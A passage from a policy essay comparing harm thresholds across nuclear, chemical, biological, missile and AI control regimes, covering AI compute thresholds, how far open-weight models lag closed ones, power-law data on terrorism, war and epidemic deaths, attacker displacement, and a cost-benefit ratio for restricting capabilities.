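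#### Why a lower threshold would hit the wrong people

Limits low enough to cover the fraudster's computer would also cover ordinary uses of AI. Puri measured the compute needed for five of these: recognising objects for self-driving cars, predicting protein structures, transcribing calls, detecting spam and training a recommendation engine. Each needed more compute than any of the harmful campaigns. A criminal could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of fake content with the compute for a single protein experiment.

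A limit strict enough to stop the fraudster would therefore stop the biologist first. The nuclear case is the reverse, because a bomb needs uranium enriched far beyond what most power stations use. Puri still thinks compute rules have some use, since mass surveillance and drone swarms get worse with scale. For smaller threats he suggests watermarks, public education, software that detects fakes, and testing models for dangerous abilities, though he lists serious problems with each.

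His finding does not rule out every reduction, though. Ten V100s running at 40 per cent efficiency for a year would perform about 1.6 × 10²² operations, less than 1/600 of the European threshold. Regulators could therefore lower the 10²⁶ threshold a long way before it covered a university laboratory. No training threshold would stop the fraudster, because he runs a model that somebody else has trained.

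### Capable models below 10²⁶

The American threshold already misses some of the models it was meant to cover. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), many of the models used considerably fewer, and the count includes the later stages of training. Another user replied that because Kaplan said only "most", Anthropic's largest models may still exceed 10²⁶.

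SB 53 does not cover a Claude model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, however capable it is. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that relying on that threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently.

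A threshold of 10²⁵ operations would be better but might not stay useful for long, since DeepSeek-V3 was trained with a third of that in 2024. The forum post goes further than the evidence when it concludes that treaties based on monitoring large clusters may fail because unmonitored ones will soon be big enough to be dangerous. Anthropic's efficiency depends on methods it keeps secret, and Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Developers also need compute for the experiments that produce better algorithms, and a count of operations in the final training run doesn't include those experiments.

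Alternatives to counting operations have gaps too. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Pretraining loss reflects better algorithms as well as more chips, but Kaplan points out that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could so differ a lot in what they can do. McCandlish wants regulators to consider a model's abilities and how fast AI is speeding up research.

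### How long the lead lasts

Rules for the largest developers can keep a dangerous ability behind filters and customer checks only until someone releases an equally capable open-weight model. Anyone can download such a model and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. The rules therefore work for roughly as long as it takes open models to match the best closed ones.

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compares models on a common index of general ability. For each open model, it finds the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Other estimates of the lag use different measures. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, and the British government's AI Security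 Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) uses the institute's own cyber tests.

| Estimate | What it compares | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open model (China's Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American open model (Amazon's Ergo) | 177 days |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
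| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6–7 months |
| AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Cyber ability | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 for most of 2025 |

Open models' delay behind closed models varies. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap then grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared. By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release. The figures start from a closed model's public release, but companies may have had equally good models in private for some time before that.

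A delay of a few months matters less if the closed models improve little in that time. By Mozilla's estimate, the length of task they can handle doubles every 5.5 months:

2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

Closed models can manage tasks about 1.74 times as long as open ones can. Mozilla finds that open models are improving faster, with the length of tasks they can manage doubling every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but trends observed over such a short period seldom last.

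Three to seven months is useful if defenders can act within that time. A software company that gets early access to a powerful model can find and fix flaws before criminals have anything similar. But users have to install the fixes. Epoch AI gave an open model, GLM 5.3, Firefox patches that had not yet reached users, and the model worked out how to attack the flaws that the patches repaired. It broke into six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each, Bogaart and colleagues report.

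Biological defences take longer to put in place. The American DNA screening policy of November 2026 takes full effect in October 2027. If a company released a closed model with a dangerous biological ability in early December 2026, an open equivalent would be online by March 2027 with a three-month delay, or by July with a seven-month delay, in both cases before the screening rules apply in full. But none of the estimates in the table measures biological ability, so the real delay could be shorter or longer.

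Chip controls could still have some effect after a model's weights are public. The best open models are far too large for the consumer hardware in Puri's simulations. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of 14 H100s:

1,100 GB ÷ 80 GB ≈ 14

Most individuals could not afford to buy 14 chips, but a small company could rent them, and the limit on remote access for Chinese companies is more than 50 times higher. Export rules can restrict how many copies of such a model a user runs at once, which matters for a large cyber campaign, but they can hardly stop someone who needs only one copy.

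The length of the delay also depends on what a few companies decide to publish. American compute thresholds give Chinese developers no reason to stop releasing weights, but if they did stop, the gap in Raschka's comparison would grow from 93 days to 177 without any change in chips or algorithms.

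## Arguments for and against concentrating controls on the worst harms

The eight cases have thresholds measured in kilograms, tonnes, deaths and arithmetic operations, so nobody can rank the cases by strictness. It is easier to compare whom each regime targets, which chokepoint it uses and what happens to the harm below its threshold.

| Case | Harm threshold | Actor assumption | Chokepoint | What covers the remainder |
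|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear safeguards** | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | A government with secret workshops ready | Enrichment and reprocessing plants | Plant guards, police, Resolution 1540 |
| **Nuclear security** | 2 kg of plutonium, or 5 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, for the strongest protection | Armed groups with inside help | Existing stocks of bomb material | Lighter protection for smaller amounts; armed forces against enemy states |
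| **Radioactive sources (US)** | Ten times the amount that could permanently injure someone | Thieves and dishonest staff | Licensed sellers and owners | Locks, inventories, voluntary federal help |
| **Chemicals** | None for the ban; 200 tonnes a year for inspecting plants that make bulk chemicals | Governments rebuilding an arsenal | Large plants and their ingredients | Criminal law, police, limits on sales to the public |
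| **Biology** | Any amount of a listed living agent; 50 letters of DNA | States, insiders, careless scientists, DNA customers | Laboratory samples, DNA suppliers | Criminal law, public health services |
| **Missiles and drones** | 500 kg carried 300 km, for the strictest rules | A government with a crude first bomb | Large engines, guidance systems | Weaker arms trade agreements, national gun laws |
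| **AI models (California)** | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident | Anyone, from novices to well-funded teams | Access to the model and its weights | Fraud, privacy and product liability law |
| **AI chips and compute** | 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ training operations | The largest developers; companies from embargoed countries | Advanced chips | General law, with little that reaches open models on ordinary computers |

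Governments ban the hostile use of chemical and biological agents in any amount, but reserve inspections and screening for a much smaller set of cases. They can therefore concentrate controls on the worst harms without permitting lesser ones. The dispute is mostly about where to direct inspectors, licensing staff and diplomatic effort.

### Where the harm lies

People who favour high-end controls often argue that a few disasters do most of the damage. Whether they are right depends on how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. The sizes of wars, terrorist attacks and many natural disasters roughly follow a power law above some minimum size:

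frequency of events of size x ∝ x^(−a)

If the exponent a is 2, events twice as large are a quarter as frequent. Newman (2005), in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, derives the share of the total that comes from events of size x or larger. For an exponent above 2:

share of harm = (x ÷ minimum size)^(2 − a)

With an exponent of 2.4, events at least 100 times the minimum size cause about 16 per cent of the harm. With 2.1, they cause about 63 per cent:

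100^(2 − 2.4) ≈ 0.16

100^(2 − 2.1) ≈ 0.63

The formula fails at 2 or below, because there is no stable average and the total depends mostly on the largest event so far.

The exponents below for terrorism come from *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007), and those for war come from *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019). For epidemics, *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) reports a different parameter, 1.62, which happens to convert to an exponent of almost the same value (1 + 1 ÷ 1.62 ≈ 1.62). The OECD is a group of mostly rich countries.

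| Events | Exponent | Minimum size | Harm from events at least 100 times the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist attacks worldwide, 1968–2006 | 2.38 | 12 deaths | 17% |
| Terrorist attacks in OECD countries | 2.02 | 13 killed or injured | 91% |
| Terrorist attacks elsewhere | 2.51 | 47 killed or injured | 10% |
| Wars between states, 1823–2003 | 1.53 | 7,061 battle deaths | The largest dominate |
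| Epidemics, 429 BC–2020 | 1.62 | About 200,000 deaths | The largest dominate |

Data on terrorism worldwide are evidence against a narrow focus. The formula covers only attacks that killed at least 12 people, and including smaller attacks weakens the case for a narrow focus further. The database contains about 39,600 deaths, of which the attack on New York in September 2001 caused 2,749. No other attack in it killed even 1,200 people. A regime that prevented every attack of that size but no others would have left 93 per cent of the deaths.

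Wars between states support the opposite conclusion. The Second World War killed 16.6 million people in battle, whereas the median war killed 7,900. Clauset puts the chance of another war at least as deadly within 100 years at 43 per cent, if whatever produces wars has not changed. He calculates that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last about another century before statisticians could tell whether it reflects a real change or luck.

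Civil wars since 1946 have caused more battle deaths in total than interstate wars, although they were smaller on average. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) counts 38 interstate wars, with an average of 93,334 battle deaths, and 191 civil wars, with an average of 20,858. That comes to about 3.5 million deaths in interstate wars and 4.0 million in civil wars. The paper also finds that escalation explains how the largest wars got so large. From one year to the next, fighting was about as likely to become ten times deadlier as ten times less deadly, although very large civil wars tended to de-escalate. A government therefore cannot always tell at the start of a conflict whether it will exceed a harm threshold.

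Deaths are most concentrated in the epidemic data. Of the 72 epidemics on Cirillo and Taleb's list, the 25 that killed more than about 200,000 people account for roughly 98 per cent of the deaths, a share that does not depend on which curve is fitted. The power-law exponent is much less certain because its standard error is so large that the true value could easily be above 2. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) reanalyses the same data and finds no evidence in favour of a power law. A log-normal curve, which makes the most extreme events rarer, fits at least as well. These outbreaks were also natural, and a pathogen that an attacker chose or designed might be very different.

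There are similar doubts about terrorism. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) could not tell a power law from a log-normal curve, although the earlier study had rejected the log-normal. Their estimates of the probability of another attack on the scale of September 2001 in the decade to 2021 ranged from 4 to 94 per cent, as *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) points out, mainly because nobody knew how many attacks there would be. The power law also does not hold for attacks within a single region or of a single type, according to *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009).

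The best reply to the terrorism figures is that the database contains no nuclear explosion or engineered epidemic, the kinds of event that high-end controls are meant to prevent. If the worldwide curve held for larger attacks, one that killed 100,000 people would happen about once in 18,000 years. Bunn's estimate for nuclear terrorism, 3.4 per cent a year, is about 600 times that annual probability. Neither figure is reliable, because the first extends the curve to 36 times its largest data point and Bunn's inputs were only illustrative.

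The database includes 19 chemical and biological attacks, with an exponent of 1.5. But the Tokyo sarin attack accounts for 96 per cent of the casualties from these attacks, and Clauset and colleagues note that its casualty count is too high.

One event that kills 100,000 people might be worse than many smaller ones that kill the same number over many years. Clauset, Walter and colleagues argue that one large war does more indirect damage than several small ones. Financial markets showed a similar pattern after terrorist attacks. American share prices fell sharply after September 2001, whereas London's recovered the day after the much smaller bombings of July 2005. But some of the extra damage comes from how governments respond. Mueller would include the invasion of Iraq, and a calmer government could have avoided that damage without preventing any attacks.

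### Whom higher costs stop

Many controls work by making a dangerous project more expensive. That stops the poorest actors first, while the richest can usually do the most damage. In this invented example, three kinds of actor threaten a country over a decade:

| Actor | Budget | Attempts | Chance of success | Deaths per success | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone attackers | $20,000 each | 100 | 10% | 5 | 50 |
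| Armed groups | $2 million each | 2 | 5% | 1,000 | 100 |
| A hostile government | $2 billion | 0.1 (one a century) | 50% | 100,000 | 5,000 |

A licensing rule that raised the cost of an attempt to $100,000 would stop the lone attackers and prevent 50 of the 5,150 expected deaths, or 1 per cent. Raising the cost to $10 million would also stop the armed groups, but would prevent only 3 per cent of the deaths. Inspections that deterred half of the government's attempts would prevent 2,500 deaths, or 49 per cent.

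The example supports targeting governments but gives little reason to rely on cost alone. Missile controls similarly slowed several programmes but did not stop Iran's or North Korea's.

The result depends on the assumption that poor actors can only do limited damage. Suppose a new tool gave each lone attacker a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 100,000 people:

100 × 1/10,000 × 100,000 = 1,000 more expected deaths

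The $100,000 rule would then prevent 1,050 of 6,150 deaths, or 17 per cent. AI companies set thresholds for novices because they fear this kind of change. If they are right, a control that stops only amateurs can still help prevent catastrophic harm.

Money is also a poor measure of ability. Aum Shinrikyo had far more money than most terrorist groups, but its biological weapons harmed nobody. And a government that can afford to get around a control may expose itself by trying. Libya could pay for centrifuges, but it had to bring them in by sea, and Western governments had the ship diverted.

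Actors, even rich ones, may also change how hard they try when they face a new obstacle. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) presents a game-theory model in which extra defence can lead an attacker to spend less, because the attack is no longer worthwhile, or to spend more to make up for the lower odds of success. Zhuang and Bier offer the model for qualitative insight and do not expect officials to set budgets with it.

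### Attackers who switch targets

A control that reduces one kind of attack may increase another. Airports began installing metal detectors in January 1973, mainly to stop hijackings. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, analyzed quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988 and found that hijackings fell after the detectors were introduced, but assassinations and other hostage-taking rose. Fortifying embassies similarly reduced sieges but increased assassinations.

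Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023), in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, report that after airports installed metal detectors, hijackers mainly turned to kidnapping, which caused more casualties than hijacking did in the 1970s. Some later got past the detectors with plastic guns or bottles of liquid they said were flammable.

CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime prevention, summarises a review of five studies of airport security. On average, the measures reduced hijackings by about six in each period studied and increased other attacks by about seven. The combined effect was not statistically significant.

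Other researchers find less switching, or displacement. Criminologists have long known that a local security measure can also reduce crime nearby, which they call a diffusion of benefits. *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion Following the Introduction of Airport Metal Detectors* (Hsu and Apel, 2015) found a mixture of displacement and diffusion among groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors were introduced. *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism* (Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall, 2018) found that tighter security inside the United States after September 2001 did not shift attacks to American targets abroad.

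There is little good evidence on either side. A systematic review summarised by Public Safety Canada found almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures. Findings about airport security also may not apply to controls on uranium enrichment, because a hijacker can change plans much more easily than a government with a half-built enrichment plant.

Robert Powell, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, studied how a government should divide a limited budget against an attacker who can see its defences. In the simplest of the four settings in Powell (2007), *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, guarding one site does nothing for the others. Suppose, for instance, that a successful attack would kill 1,000 people at a stadium or 400 at a railway station, and that an attack on the unguarded station would certainly succeed. Guards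 at the stadium are useful until they cut the chance of success there to 40 per cent:

1,000 × 0.40 = 400 expected deaths at either site

If an attacker wants to kill as many people as possible, adding more guards only at a stadium will send the attacker to a station instead. The government should start protecting both.

The possibility that attackers will switch weapons is a good argument against guarding only the worst target, but it is weaker when the alternatives do far less harm. If controls on nuclear bomb material lead a group to abandon a plot with a 1 per cent chance of killing 100,000 people, they prevent 1,000 expected deaths. If the group sets off a truck bomb instead, with a 20 per cent chance of killing 100 people, the switch adds 20 expected deaths. The controls still reduce expected deaths by 980, although people near the truck face a greater risk. But if the group finds another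 catastrophic weapon that is nearly as promising, most of the benefit disappears. Controls on the most harmful weapons therefore need to cover close substitutes, including alternative sources such as DNA suppliers that do not screen orders, before they cover lesser weapons.

The attacker's aims matter too. *The Interdependence Between Homeland Security Efforts of a State* (2011) models a government protecting two sites, one of which it values more. If the government knows what the terrorist wants, it should steer the attack towards the site it values less only when that site is relatively more attractive to the terrorist than to the government. A group that wants publicity might settle for a truck bomb, but Aum probably would not have, because it wanted an apocalypse.

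Powell also considers defences that attackers cannot avoid as easily by switching targets. Intelligence work can protect every site at once because it tracks the group rather than the target. Public health services can protect people from both bioterrorism and natural disease, and a natural virus does not choose where to spread based on the defences in place. These measures do not need a harm threshold.

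### Cost, consent and fairness

High thresholds limit how many people are subject to controls. The American chemical security programme covered 7 per cent of the country's chemical facilities. Lowering a compute limit would have stopped biologists before it stopped Puri's simulated fraudsters. Governments are more likely to accept a rule that leaves most of their industry alone.

Governments may still want something in return for accepting narrow controls. Harris finds that where governments do not agree that a threat is serious, they are unlikely to accept limits without a large enough reward. Developing countries generally worry less than Western ones about the risks of biological research, and some see oversight as a disguised way to deny them technology. Narrow controls would restrict these countries less than broad ones, so there would be less to compensate them for.

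One problem with concentrating controls on the worst harms is that the countries that already have a technology often decide which harms those are. The five recognised nuclear powers refused to give up their weapons, so the NPT's main restrictions fell on everyone else. When Mohamed ElBaradei, a former head of the IAEA, proposed international control of nuclear fuel production, governments showed little enthusiasm. Even some countries that could already enrich uranium or reprocess fuel were unwilling to limit what they might acquire later. The United States relaxed its interpretation of the missile rules for drones after its manufacturers began losing sales.

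A high threshold does not have to produce this inequality. The chemical and biological weapons treaties apply the same ban to every member, and the United States destroyed its chemical stockpile under the chemical treaty. Compute thresholds put the heaviest duties on the largest developers and spare their small rivals, although chip export rules favour countries that already have the chips. The inequality comes from exempting those who already hold the technology. Negotiators could drop the exemption and keep the high threshold, but the nuclear powers would probably not have signed the NPT without an exemption.

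Narrow controls may also suit some countries better than others. In the terrorism data, very large attacks cause an estimated 91 per cent of the harm from attacks above the minimum size in OECD countries, but only 10 per cent elsewhere. About nine in ten attacks happened outside the OECD. Rich countries thus have reason to fear rare, very large attacks, while poorer ones may lose many more people to ordinary bombs and guns. The data probably overstate the contrast, because New York in 2001 and Tokyo in 1995 account for nearly half of the OECD casualties, and the Tokyo count is inflated. Still, the contrast may help explain why Annan, who led an organisation of mostly poor countries, complained about small arms.

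Supporters of high-end controls can answer that a nuclear war or a pandemic would hurt poor countries too, perhaps more than rich ones, because poor countries' hospitals have less spare capacity. That justifies including those countries in the regime, but it doesn't explain why action on the harms they suffer more often should wait.

### When to restrict the capability itself

So far the arguments have been about how much harm is enough. Markus Anderljung and Julian Hazell of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in Oxford, consider when society should restrict a capability at all, instead of dealing with its misuse. In Anderljung and Hazell (2023), *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, they describe a "Misuse Chain": someone obtains a capability and misuses it, the misuse causes harm, and others respond. They generally prefer to intervene late in the chain, because a court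 knows what a person actually did, while a licensing officer has to guess. But they think it makes sense to restrict the capability when:

- later measures do not work well enough, as with nuclear weapons, which are very hard to defend against
- the harm is large, either in absolute terms or compared with the benefits
- the restriction can affect misuse while leaving ordinary use mostly alone

They combine the last two conditions in a ratio:

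(misuses ÷ uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use) × (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught) × (effect on each misuse caught ÷ effect on each use caught)

If the result is above 1, the restriction prevents more harm than the benefits it blocks are worth. The result can vary widely, as two hypothetical examples show.

Suppose that one DNA order in a million is malicious and would do $1 billion of harm on average, while an ordinary order is worth $1,000 to its buyer. Screening catches 90 per cent of malicious orders and stops them completely. It also flags 1 per cent of ordinary orders, which lose a tenth of their value through delay:

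1/1,000,000 × 1,000,000 × 90 × 10 = 900

Now suppose that an AI company tries to block phishing emails. There is one malicious request for every 1,000 ordinary ones. It does $10 of harm on average, because most phishing fails, and an ordinary request is worth $1. For accuracy, take the figures that Anderljung and Hazell cite for an OpenAI tool that tried to recognise AI-written text. It caught 26 per cent of such text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of other text. If the company refuses every request it flags:

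1/1,000 × 10 × (26 ÷ 9) × 1 ≈ 0.03

The phishing filter would cost more than 30 times what it saved. DNA screening would be worthwhile even if the $1 billion figure were a hundred times too high. This is partly because of the size of the harm and partly because screening is much better at distinguishing the two kinds of customer.

The ratio can justify controls on much smaller harms too. Anderljung and Hazell's example is DeepNude, an application that removed the clothes from photographs of real people. No single use came near a catastrophe threshold, but controls would have blocked hardly any good uses. Caesium blood irradiators are a less extreme case because they save lives, but hospitals can replace them with machines that contain no caesium. Chlorine is the opposite case because it can kill many people, but no targeted restriction would keep it from a government with waterworks.

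Anderljung and Hazell's hardest case is software that predicts toxic chemicals. In 2021, two researchers changed the settings of MegaSyn, a drug discovery program, so that it looked for poisons instead of avoiding them. Within hours, the program had listed more than 40,000 toxins on a 2015 laptop and predicted that some would be deadlier than known nerve agents. Anderljung and Hazell suggest keeping such programs on the developer's own servers, where the developer can filter the results and record who asked for them. They accept that a determined person could build another version from public data. They think it is probably more important to control chokepoints, in this case the companies and materials needed to make the chemicals.

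They also warn that publishing the exact limits and how officials detect violations lets offenders stay just inside the rules. Nvidia's A800 chip and Russia's Iskander-E missile were both designed to fall just under published limits. But exporters need to know whether they may sell a product before they build it, and other governments need to be able to check that the rule-makers apply the rules to their friends. Nuclear regulators have a workable compromise. They publish the requirement to defend a plant against a defined attacker but keep the assumed number of attackers secret.
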